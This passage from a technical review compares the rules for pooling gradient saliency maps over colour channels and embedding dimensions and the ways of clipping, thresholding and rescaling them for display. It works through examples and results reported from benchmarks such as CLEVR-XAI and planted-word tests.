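where x_R, x_G and x_B are the pixel's own values. This is gradient times input, summed over the channels, with the sign removed at the end. The result depends on the pixel's colour as well as its gradient. With the gradients of pixel A, a pixel with the colour (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) gets 0, and one with the colour (0.8, 0.2, 0) gets 2.4.

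The network received images with the local background subtracted, so scaling a pixel's values changes how much it stands out from its surroundings. A pixel that matches its surroundings has values near zero and nearly vanishes from the map, whatever its gradient.

In their example maps, the restriction stopped the highlighted areas from spreading beyond the lesions but did not remove false highlights on nearby blood vessels. Those arise inside the network, where layers that shrink the image make the gradients for a lesion and its neighbours share part of their path back. Quellec and colleagues reduced them by adding a training penalty that favours maps with few non-zero pixels. Their score for locating lesions rose from 0.499 to 0.600, while the score for detecting disease in the whole image barely changed (0.948 and 0.947). No rule for pooling the colour channels could have achieved this,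 because pooling treats each pixel separately.

### Pooling as a separate part of the method

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, split saliency methods into two phases, extraction and aggregation. Extraction takes a layer that applies the same weights at every position and computes each position's contribution to the gradient of those weights, which is a vector or a matrix. Aggregation, their term for pooling, reduces that vector or matrix to one number. If the network has no suitable layer, they imagine inserting one that leaves its input unchanged and consider how a training step would alter its weights.

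The plain gradient map takes the largest absolute value in the gradient vector at each position. Multiplying each channel's gradient by its activation and taking the signed sum gives what Rebuffi and colleagues call linear approximation, which is gradient times input applied inside the network. For a convolutional layer, each position's contribution is a matrix that pairs every output channel with every input channel. Neither the maximum nor the sum has a clear meaning for such a matrix, so their NormGrad method uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In its simplest form, the matrix holds every product of a gradient value and an activation, and its norm equals the length of the gradient vector times the length of the activation vector.

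Suppose a position has two channels with gradients (3, −4) and activations (1, 2). The matrix entries are 3, 6, −4 and −8, and their norm is √125, or about 11.2. The plain gradient map gives 4, and linear approximation gives 3 − 8 = −5. NormGrad would give the same value if both channels favoured the class. Selective NormGrad, a variant, keeps only the positive products before taking the norm, which leaves 3.

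The comparison uses the Pointing Game, which counts a hit when a map's highest point falls on the target object or within 15 pixels of it. The images come from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with marked objects. The difficult subset contains cases in which the target object covers less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is present. The table gives each method's hit percentage at its best layer.

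| Map | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16 | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, largest absolute value | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| Gradient, signed sum | 80.0 | 62.9 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| Linear approximation (signed sum) | 90.2 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 | 72.2 | 81.9 | 64.8 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 72.6 |

On ResNet-50, the first two rows differ only in pooling, because both versions did best at the same layer. The signed sum scored 4 points lower on all images and 7 points lower on the difficult ones. The gap is larger on VGG-16, but the best layers differ there, so pooling may not account for all of it.

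The signed sum did well, however, when Rebuffi and colleagues applied it to gradients multiplied by activations. Summing these products estimates how much the position contributes to the score, whereas summing gradients alone gives the effect of increasing hundreds of unrelated channels by the same amount, a change that may never occur in the network.

Signed sums also distinguished between classes. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Rebuffi and colleagues compared the maps for the most and least likely classes, and the maps made with signed sums were negatively correlated. The researchers explained this by describing the sum as a vote in which channels count for or against a class.

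### CLEVR-XAI

A test of pooling rules is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows which pixels the network should use. Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, built such a test from CLEVR, a program that generates pictures of simple three-dimensional objects and questions about them. Their 10,000 pictures each show 3 to 10 objects of varying shape, colour, size and material on a grey background. Each of the 39,761 questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", concerns a single object, and the generator records which pixels belong to it. The network answered 98.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and the group evaluated the maps for those 39,027 answers.

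The evaluation used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on the right object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's K top-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The average object covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a random map would score about 0.03 on either measure.

Osman and colleagues saw no consensus on pooling, so they tried six rules on each method. These were the five above, with the absolute value of the signed sum replacing the signed sum itself, and the squared Euclidean norm. The table gives average scores for gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP.

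| Pooling rule | Mass: gradient × input | Mass: integrated gradients | Mass: LRP | Rank: gradient × input | Rank: integrated gradients | Rank: LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Euclidean norm, squared | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
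| Absolute value of the signed sum | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Signed sum, positives only | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The three norms hardly differ in rank accuracy, as the limit on their disagreement would suggest. The largest absolute value scores highest for every method, but only 0.02 above the sum of absolute values. For integrated gradients, letting the channels cancel lowers the score by another 0.04, and discarding the negative sums lowers it by 0.13 more. Discarding them blanks out many of the object's own pixels, so too few remain to fill the top ranks. It doesn't harm mass accuracy, because it removes value outside the object as well as on it. The last three rows are identical for LRP because the version in this test produces no negative values.

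Squaring has a large effect on mass accuracy but none on rank accuracy, since it leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. If a map has the value 3 on an object that fills half of it and 1 elsewhere, squaring raises its mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.9. The gain shows that the highest values were already mostly on the right object. It is not evidence about how to treat colour, since any other way of stretching the top of the range would have a similar effect.

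Other choices mattered more than the choice among norms. For example, integrated gradients scored 0.53 in rank accuracy with the average colour of the images as its reference, but 0.27 with a black reference, about the same as gradient times input.

These results apply only indirectly to the plain input gradient. All three methods in the table combine gradients or weights with the input's values, so their channel values are contributions to the score, and the argument about small changes to a pixel does not apply to them. The Pointing Game results are for bare gradients, but in inner layers with far more than three channels. Both tests also give higher scores to maps that locate the object, which assumes that the network relies on the object. That assumption is safer for CLEVR, with its plain background, than for photographs, although CLEVR's recorded outlines leave out the objects' shadows,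 which the network could have used to judge shape.

### Giving each method its best rule

The benchmark's final version, Arras, Osman and Samek's *CLEVR-XAI* (2022), covers eleven methods and adds 100,000 complex questions. Its main tables show each method with the settings, including the pooling rule, that gave it the highest score on the simple questions. For rank accuracy, the largest absolute value was the best rule for every method that needed pooling. For mass accuracy, the best rule was the squared Euclidean norm, in some cases restricted to positive values.

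This practice reduces the risk that a method scores poorly only because the pooling rule suits it badly, which readers would mistake for a fault in the method. Keeping only positive sums, for example, would have cut the rank accuracy of integrated gradients by more than a third but barely changed that of LRP. The group also chose the settings on simple questions and kept them for the complex ones, where the order of the methods stayed largely the same. This gives some protection against settings that merely fit the test, although the network and the style of picture did not change.

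The drawback is that the scores describe maps few people look at, since the standard recipe adds absolute values and doesn't square them. With that rule, LRP's mass accuracy in the 2020 results was 0.53 instead of 0.80. A user without recorded outlines also can't find the best rule for a new network.

Reporting only each method's best score can hide how much a ranking depends on the pooling rule. Osman and colleagues also measured how much of each map fell on any object rather than the background. With the squared norm, integrated gradients scored 0.97 and LRP 0.90. LRP scored higher with each of the other five rules, for example 0.84 to 0.78 with the largest absolute value, but integrated gradients ranks first when only the best scores are reported.

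Tuning also gives methods with more settings more chances to score well. Between the two versions of the benchmark, the best rank accuracy of gradient times input rose from 0.28 to 0.31 after the group added the option of squaring the gradient. LRP rose from 0.69 to 0.72 with a different rule for the input layer, and integrated gradients stayed at 0.53. Samek helped to develop LRP. In *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an announcement from his Berlin research institute, BIFOLD, he said the group was "extremely happy" with how well LRP had done.

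LRP beat the other two methods at finding the right object with all six pooling rules on both measures, so the choice of pooling doesn't explain its lead. But comparing methods pooled with different rules could have reversed the order for mass accuracy, because integrated gradients scored 0.68 with the squared norm and LRP scored 0.53 with the signed sum. This couldn't happen for rank accuracy, where LRP's lowest score, 0.67, was well above the highest for integrated gradients.

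Plain gradients reached a rank accuracy of 0.34 in the final version with their best settings, and guided backpropagation reached 0.53. Grad-CAM, which produces one value per position and needs no colour pooling, scored 0.17. Arras and colleagues noted that the weight-randomisation test had given the opposite result.

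## How embedding dimensions are combined into one value per token

The choice of pooling rule matters more for text than for colour, because nobody can check hundreds of embedding coordinates one by one. The results of different rules can also differ more for text. The sum of absolute values is at most √d times the Euclidean norm, where d is the number of values, and √d is 1.7 for three colour channels but 27.7 for the 768 coordinates of a BERT-base embedding. Small input changes are also less natural for text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a small step away from the embedding of "good" usually doesn't reach the embedding of another word.

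### The rules

Write g₁, …, g_d for a token's gradient and e₁, …, e_d for its embedding. Five rules are common:

Mean: (g₁ + … + g_d) / d

Signed sum: g₁ + … + g_d

L1 norm: |g₁| + … + |g_d|

L2 norm: √( g₁² + … + g_d² )

Dot product: e₁g₁ + … + e_d g_d

The signed sum is the mean multiplied by the number of embedding dimensions, so the two always rank tokens in the same order. As with colour channels, each norm gives the largest effect that a change of limited size to the embedding can have. The dot product is gradient times input summed over the dimensions, and it gives a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the embedding were replaced with zeros.

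Some researchers multiply each coordinate by its gradient and then take the L2 norm of the products, √( (e₁g₁)² + … + (e_d g_d)² ), which removes the sign. Papers call both this norm and the dot product "gradient times input". The mean of the products is the dot product divided by d.

Suppose an embedding has only four coordinates, and a film review contains the words "dull" and "plot" with the gradients below.

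| Rule | "dull": (3, −3, 3, −3) | "plot": (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Signed sum | 0 | 4 |
| L1 norm | 12 | 4 |
| L2 norm | 6 | 2 |

The mean and the signed sum rank "plot" first and give "dull" a score of zero, while both norms score "dull" three times as high as "plot". The dot product depends on the embedding as well as the gradient. For "dull" it is 6 if the embedding is (1, −1, 0, 0), −6 if it is (−1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 if it is (1, 1, 0, 0).

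### Rotating the axes

One way to choose among these rules is to check which depend on the directions of the embedding's axes, which are arbitrary. If someone rotates all the embeddings of a trained network and adds a first step that rotates them back, the new network gives every text the same score as the old one, so its saliency map should arguably be the same too. The gradients rotate with the embeddings.

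A 45-degree rotation turns each pair of coordinates (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). The gradient of "dull" becomes (4.24, 0, 4.24, 0) and that of "plot" becomes (0, 1.41, 0, 1.41).

| Rule | "dull" before | "dull" after | "plot" before | "plot" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 2.12 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Signed sum | 0 | 8.49 | 4 | 2.83 |
| L1 norm | 12 | 8.49 | 4 | 2.83 |
| L2 norm | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

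Only the L2 norm stays the same, because it is the length of the gradient vector, which a rotation does not change. The mean and the signed sum now rank "dull" first. The L1 norm keeps the same order here, but a rotation can reverse its order for other gradients. For example, the gradients (2, 2) and (3, 0) have L1 norms of 4 and 3 before the rotation, and 2.83 and 4.24 after it.

The dot product does not change either, since the embedding and the gradient rotate together. But the L2 norm of the elementwise products does change. For an embedding of (2, 0) and a gradient of (0, 3), the norm is 0 before the rotation and 4.24 after.

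The L1 norm depends on the choice of axes, but this probably matters little in practice. If each token's 768 gradient values are spread roughly like random noise around zero, its L1 norm is about 22 times its L2 norm, so both norms rank the tokens the same way. The rankings differ when some tokens have gradients concentrated in a few coordinates.

### The mean against the L2 norm

The mean has done badly in tests. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) compared it with the L2 norm on BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time). The networks judged whether one sentence follows from another and whether film reviews and tweets were positive or negative. The study scored each kind of map on five properties, including its overlap with words that people had marked as important and the drop in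 performance after masking the top-ranked words. The scores were scaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged.

The L2 norm did better than the mean in 26 of 27 comparisons by Atanasova and colleagues. For gradient times input on BERT, the L2 norm scored 0.80 on sentence pairs, 0.68 on reviews and 0.75 on tweets, while the mean scored 0.36, 0.43 and 0.31. They suspected that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. For the plain gradient, the two rules hardly differed (0.77 and 0.78 on sentence pairs), probably because their software returned absolute values for this method, as Captum does by default. The mean of absolute values is the L1 norm divided by the number of embedding dimensions.

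Zaman and Belinkov (2022) tested the same two rules without deleting any words in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They gave multilingual networks a pair of sentences in English and the same pair in Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French, and automatically matched words across the two versions. They argued that a sound map should give matching words similar importance, so they measured the rank correlation between the two maps. In a separate experiment, they compared maps of English sentences with words that people had highlighted. Higher values are better in both tests.

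| Method | Across languages: mean | Across languages: L2 | Human highlights: mean | Human highlights: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The table's guided backpropagation results are in effect a test of the plain signed gradient. Guided backpropagation changes only how gradients pass through ReLU units, and these networks use a different kind of unit, so it should return the ordinary signed gradient. The L2 results for the two methods are identical to four decimal places. The mean of the signed gradient therefore had a correlation of 0.003 across languages, while the mean of its absolute values reached 0.57.

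BERT's design may explain this. Near the start, BERT normalises each embedding by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation, so adding the same amount to every coordinate leaves the score unchanged. The signed sum of a token's gradient measures how the score responds to such a change, so it must be zero when the gradient is taken before normalisation. The gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) in the invented example for "plot" could not occur there. A program that computes the mean of these gradients returns only rounding errors.

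The test across languages is also flawed, because it can give a high score to a method that ignores the predicted class. One such method, which records only the size of the network's internal values, reached a correlation of 0.70 with the L2 norm, almost as high as gradient times input. Matching words may have embeddings of similar size in both languages, which would raise the correlation even if the map explained nothing about the prediction. The same method scored much lower, 0.44, against the human highlights. Removal tests showed little difference between the rules. When Zaman and Belinkov deleted the top-ranked words, the predicted probability fell by 0.295 for gradient times input with the mean and by 0.315 with the L2 norm. They blamed the deletions, which produce sentences unlike any the network saw in training.

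### Planted words

In both studies, the mean of gradient times input is the dot product divided by the number of embedding dimensions, so the dot product did badly too. Two experiments with known answers show that its performance depends on the network.

In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) built artificial patient records from sentences in real hospital notes. They labelled a record "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a racing heart, and didn't negate them. They then trained LSTMs on the records and checked how many of the words behind each label appeared among the top-ranked words, ignoring whether a word's score was positive or negative.

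| LSTM | L2 norm | Signed sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden units, 50-dimensional embeddings | 23.7% | 21.5% | 35.4% |
| 50 hidden units, 100-dimensional embeddings | 38.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| 50 hidden units, 50-dimensional embeddings | 26.5% | 25.1% | 36.1% |

The dot product performed best each time, but it found at most half of the correct words, partly because the list of correct words includes every infection and inflammation term in the record, and a network can reach the right answer from a few of them. In one record labelled "not septic", the signs of the dot product also made sense. "Infection" and the word "negative" that ruled it out counted for the label, and "altered mental status" counted against it. The signed sum often gave the same words the opposite sign.

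In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted artificial words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments and made the labels depend on them, to ensure that the network used those words. The label depended on a single word in the simplest version, on two words appearing together in another, and on the order of two words in a third. Networks trained on these texts classified new texts with planted words almost perfectly, while networks trained on the original texts were right only half the time, so the planted words must have been decisive.

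The experiments tested each rule on nine combinations of dataset and shortcut and measured the share of planted words among the one or two top-ranked tokens. The averages below cover all nine combinations.

| Rule | BERT: average | BERT: range | LSTM: average | LSTM: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.98 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.29–1.00 |
| L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.61 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20–0.60 |
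| Dot product | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.82 | 0.35–1.00 |

On BERT, the two norms found nearly every planted word, and their results were indistinguishable. The mean was right about 40% of the time on every dataset. This would be expected if its sign were arbitrary, because an important word would then rank near the top in some texts and near the bottom in others. On the LSTM, the dot product was clearly better than the norms, as Sushil and colleagues had found. Bastings and colleagues suggested that skip connections make BERT's gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

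The comparison by Atanasova's group gives the opposite result for LSTMs. On sentence pairs, the mean of gradient times input scored 0.43 and the L2 norm scored 0.82. Their score averages five properties, at most one of which measures how well a method finds the decisive words. The planted-word test is better evidence for someone who wants to find such words, although it covers only English texts with two possible labels and one trained network per setting.

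The norms' lack of sign is also less important here than it may seem. The planted words always support the label that the network chooses, so a dot product with reliable signs would also have ranked them at the top of BERT's maps. The rules can differ so much that, for one sentence about a film in the study, the L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest importance of all the tokens and the dot product gave it the lowest.

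Because of this result, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) chose the L2 norm for BERT in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. Ebert and Filippova had also worked on the earlier study. The three researchers took 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative and grouped them by the most important words in their maps. One group consisted almost entirely of reviews containing a rating such as "3 / 10", which gives away the label, and it included half of the 245 such reviews. The L2 norm can therefore reveal shortcuts that researchers did not insert, at least when they are as obvious as this one.

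### Words that count against a class

A norm is never negative, so it can't show that a word counts against a class. If a norm-based map for "positive review" highlights "questionable", a reader can't tell whether the word raised or lowered the score. In an example review from *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, the mean, both norms and the dot product all marked "questionable" as important, but of the four, only the dot product gave it a negative value.

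The paper also shows where the sign goes, by deriving the exact gradient for a small attention model. Each attention head in this model gives every token t a weight α_t and a contribution s_t, which can be positive or negative, and adds up the products α_t s_t. With a single head, the gradient for token t has the form

g_t = α_t (a + c_t b)

The L2 norm of a token's gradient is α_t times the length of a + c_t b, where α_t is the token's weight, the vectors a and b are the same for every token, and c_t is proportional to the gap between the token's contribution and the weighted average contribution. If two tokens have the same weight and contribute +2 and −2, the average contribution is 0, and a is perpendicular to b, then their norms are identical.

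The dot product of a with the token's embedding is s_t, so the dot product of the whole gradient with the embedding is

α_t s_t + α_t c_t (e_t · b)

The term α_t s_t is exactly what the token adds to the score, with the correct sign. The rest of the dot product arises because changing a word also changes how much weight the head gives it, and this can outweigh α_t s_t and reverse the sign. The result holds for one layer without skip connections. In a deep network such as BERT, a token has no such exact share of the score, and the planted-word results suggest that the sign of the dot product is often wrong.

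Some researchers have rejected norms because they lack a sign. In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean instead and found a planted word in only 12 to 13 per cent of film-review sentences. Bastings and colleagues attributed the low rate to the use of the mean. The mean's sign shows only whether raising every coordinate by the same amount would raise the score, not whether the word supports the class.

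A safer way to find the direction of a word's effect is to use a norm to pick out the important words, then mask each one and see whether the score rises or falls. Masking can produce unnatural text, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained networks on partly masked texts so that masked input would resemble the training data. They also defined signed and absolute versions of existing importance measures, and noted that papers often omit which version they used, so readers have to check the code.

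### Large language models

Recent work on large language models still uses several rules. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) scores a source passage by summing the L1 norms of its tokens. Since norms are never negative, this sum tends to grow with passage length. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the L1 norm for the plain gradient and the L2 norm for gradient times input, citing results that Atanasova and colleagues obtained on much smaller classifiers.

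*ABLE* uses the dot product because it needs only one forward and one backward pass and is easier to analyse mathematically. A norm needs the same two passes, so speed is no reason to prefer the dot product.

The most direct comparison is in *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the L2 norm of the gradient and the L2 norm of the products on six language models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to predict the last word of either a story passage from LAMBADA, a dataset in which the clues are spread over many sentences, or an English translation of a German text. Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct word. A more negative change is better, and the standard error is about 0.01 or 0.02.

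| Model | Stories: gradient | Stories: products | Translation: gradient | Translation: products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.30 | −1.28 | −1.06 | −1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −1.16 | −1.12 | −0.78 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.68 | −1.72 | −1.24 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.34 | −1.39 | −1.01 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −1.64 | −1.56 | −1.30 | −1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.78 | −1.70 | −1.06 | −1.17 |

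Each rule did better in six of the twelve comparisons. The gradient norm did better on both LLaMA models and the norm of the products on both Qwen models, while the result for Gemma depended on the task. Their scores differed by at most 0.11, and both rules were far better than a random choice of tokens, which scored between −0.18 and −0.42. Replacing the tokens with a padding symbol instead of zeros left the pattern for LLaMA and Qwen much the same, but the gap for Gemma almost disappeared.

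The quantity being differentiated sometimes mattered more than the pooling rule. Liu and colleagues also took the L2 norm of the gradient of the model's overall confidence, instead of the score for one word. On the story passages, this improved the result for Qwen2.5 3B to −1.55.

Both rules in the table are unsigned, and Liu and colleagues did not test the dot product. Their test would have suited it well, because the test replaces embeddings with zeros and the dot product estimates the effect of that change. Their results support either norm for finding the words these models depend on, but they don't show whether the dot product's poor performance on BERT carries over to large language models.

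## What clipping and rescaling show and what they remove

Pooling leaves one value per pixel or word, but these values often differ too much for all of them to be visible on one brightness scale. A screen typically has 256 levels of brightness, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Suppose a map has five pixels with the values 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Dividing by the largest value and multiplying by 255 gives brightnesses of 255, 10, 8, 5 and 3, so one pixel looks white and the other four look black. Clipping at 4 replaces the 100 with 4, and the same rescaling then gives 255, 255, 191, 128 and 64. All five pixels are now visible, but the first two look the same, even though the first value was 25 times the second.

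### The fireboat

Real maps have this problem because gradient values have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Smilkov and colleagues noted that other researchers had already used this property to build adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that people can't see but that fool a network.

Sundararajan and colleagues computed an integrated gradients map, with a black reference, for a photograph that a network had labelled "fireboat". They kept the positive values and scaled them by the largest one. The resulting picture showed some jets of water on the left, but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-ranked pixels, which held 7.7 per cent of the map's total. Across 63 images, it took about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels to cover 80 per cent of the total,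 whether the maps came from integrated gradients, gradient times input or guided backpropagation.

The largest value in the fireboat map was about 25 times the value at which the sum, added from the largest down, reached 75 per cent of the total. On a screen, a pixel with that lower value would have a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which looks black. Clipping the map at the 99th percentile reduced the largest value to 5 times the pixel's value and raised the pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible.

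These two ratios also show how heavy the tail is. If the cap reduced the ratio from 25 to 5, the largest value must have been five times the 99th percentile. For a million values from a bell curve, the largest would be only about twice the 99th percentile. In an image of a million pixels, the cap gives about 10,000 of them the same maximum brightness. Their original values differ by up to a factor of five, but a viewer can no longer see those differences or find the pixel to which the network is most sensitive.

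Captum's default cap removes far less. It leaves unchanged the values that make up the first 98 per cent of the total, counting from the smallest. If 500 pixels hold 7.7 per cent of a map, the top 2 per cent of the total lies in at most about 130 pixels, and only those would reach the cap. Neither rule helps if the extreme values are too large a share of the map. In the five-pixel example, the 99th percentile is 96.16 and Captum's cap is 100, so the picture stays almost entirely black.

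### What the eye doctors preferred

Sundararajan's group asked five ophthalmologists whether a viewer benefits from seeing more of the map. They used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs. They drew each integrated gradients map twice, once unclipped and once with values above the 95th percentile capped and those below the 30th set to zero.

The comparison covered 87 images, and two of the five doctors judged each one. A doctor first graded the photograph without any map, then saw both versions side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported the diagnosis. The doctors preferred the unclipped version about two to one. They reported that the unclipped maps more often missed important features and that the clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. Doctors who chose the clipped version usually did so because the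 unclipped one had missed something. In one photograph of severe disease, for example, the unclipped map left out many small haemorrhages, and both doctors preferred the clipped one.

The researchers concluded that their clipping had probably been too aggressive. The result is weak evidence about the standard recipe, which caps at the 99th percentile and has no lower cut-off. The 95th-percentile cap gives five times as many pixels full brightness as the standard cap and brightens everything below it. The study also changed both ends of the range at once, so it is unclear which change the doctors disliked.

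The evaluation measured doctors' preferences, not the accuracy of the diagnoses, and a highlight that a doctor finds irrelevant may still correctly show what the network used. One clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the retinal photograph, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that only certain cameras produce the notch and that those cameras had taken a disproportionate share of the pictures of some grades of disease. If so, the clipped map had exposed a flaw in the network. A developer would want to see this highlight, even though a doctor looking for support for a diagnosis would reasonably rate it poorly.

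In a second comparison, on 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines around the highlighted regions to the clipped maps, again by about two to one. Drawing the outlines involved removing small specks, and the outlines missed important features more often. Doctors gave missed features as the reason in 31 of the 36 cases in which they did not choose the outline. The group had no time to compare outlines with unclipped maps.

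### Clipping against thresholding

Clipping makes faint pixels brighter, whereas thresholding turns them black. Two ways of thresholding give different pictures. One sets every value below the cut-off to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The other raises those values to the cut-off, then stretches the range so that the cut-off becomes 0. The table shows both methods for the five pixels, with a cap of 4 and a cut-off of 2.

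| Value | Cap only | Cap, then zero below 2 | Cap, then raise to 2 and stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The second method also changes the relative brightness of the pixels that stay visible. The pixel with the value 3 is half as bright as the pixel with the value 4, instead of three-quarters as bright. Sundararajan and colleagues write in one place that their lower cut-off sets values to zero and in another that it raises them to the 30th percentile, so a reader can't tell which version the doctors saw.

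Published cut-offs vary widely. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) thresholds maps of chest X-rays at the 50th percentile, after taking absolute values and smoothing. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) uses the stretching method with a cap at the 99th percentile and a cut-off at the 80th, which turns four-fifths of the pixels black. If 15 per cent of the pixels hold 80 per cent of the map's total, as the fireboat group's measurements suggest, the top 20 per cent hold more than that, and the black pixels hold less than a fifth.

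The usual justification for thresholding is that faint values are noise. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* by replacing one corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels, which carried no information about the class. The trained network's gradients were not zero in that corner. The researchers concluded that saliency maps can highlight completely uninformative features, though they cautioned that this does not make all noise in a map irrelevant. Their conclusion is too strong for a map of sensitivity, because a nonzero gradient correctly shows that the score is sensitive to the corner, even though the corner was useless for the task.

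Thresholding also can't remove noise with large values. Kim and colleagues compared their method, RectGrad, with older ones by eye, after thresholding the older methods' maps at the 95th percentile so that all the maps had a similar number of visible pixels. The older methods still left more noise in the background. In a photograph of a lighter, for instance, the plain gradient gave large values to a uniform background. The group traced this to small irrelevant gradients in the upper layers that grow on the way back to the input, so RectGrad applies its threshold in every layer instead of once at the end.

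The choice of cut-off can change whether a viewer concludes that the network uses an object's surroundings. With the same network and the same photographs of cabbage butterflies, RectGrad highlighted the butterfly together with nearby flowers or grass when the cut-off was between the 80th and 90th percentiles, but mainly the spots on the wings when it was above the 95th.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, measured the effect of a threshold on a finished map. They built a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews and tested it on 368 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. They made their maps by blurring regions of the image instead of using gradients, but a threshold works the same way on both. They set the lowest 80 per cent of values to zero for display and compared the result with the full map.

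| Measure | Full map | Lowest 80% set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (how well the ranking separates edited pixels from the rest) | 0.486 | 0.434 |
| Share of the map's total inside the edited region | 0.278 | 0.476 |

Thresholding lowered average precision and raised the share of saliency inside the region. Average precision fell because it depends on the order of the pixels, and a threshold erases the order among the pixels it turns black. The share rose because most of the faint values lay outside the region. Reporting only the share could make thresholding look like a large improvement, although it added no information to the map. The direction of these changes is more certain than the absolute scores, because the editing tools often altered pixels outside the region they were asked to edit.

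### What happens to overall size

Dividing each map by its own largest value, or by its own cap, gives it the full range of brightness. Three pixels with the values 8, 4 and 2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and so do three pixels with the values 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The two pictures are identical, although the score is a hundred times as sensitive to the first three pixels.

Such scaling is still common. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), a benchmark of saliency methods, takes the absolute value of every map and stretches it to the range 0 to 1 before scoring it. The stated reason is that scores should depend on where a map places importance, not on arbitrary differences in scale between methods. This is reasonable for questions about one image at a time. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, raw scores for the objects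 in a picture did not predict where people looked, while the two larger models showed the expected effect under all three forms of normalisation. The task was to predict which object attracts the eye, so the relative scores within each picture mattered more than their overall size.

The loss matters more when a weak result is informative. Kuturin's group considers an empty map an appropriate result for a genuine photograph, because it contains no forgery to highlight. But dividing a map by its own maximum makes at least one pixel white unless every value is zero.

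In practice, a map with very small values can look blank for a different reason. To avoid dividing by zero, many programs add a small constant ε to the denominator:

(value − min) / (max − min + ε)

If rescaling divides by the map's range R plus a small constant ε, the brightest pixel has the value R / (R + ε). That value is 0.99 if R is 100 times ε and 0.5 if R equals ε. If R is a tenth of ε, it is 0.09 and the picture looks empty. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports this problem for maps from the late layers of a network. The paper notes that a smaller ε can bring a blank map back, but that finding the right size takes trial and error. A map can therefore look blank just because its range is smaller than ε.

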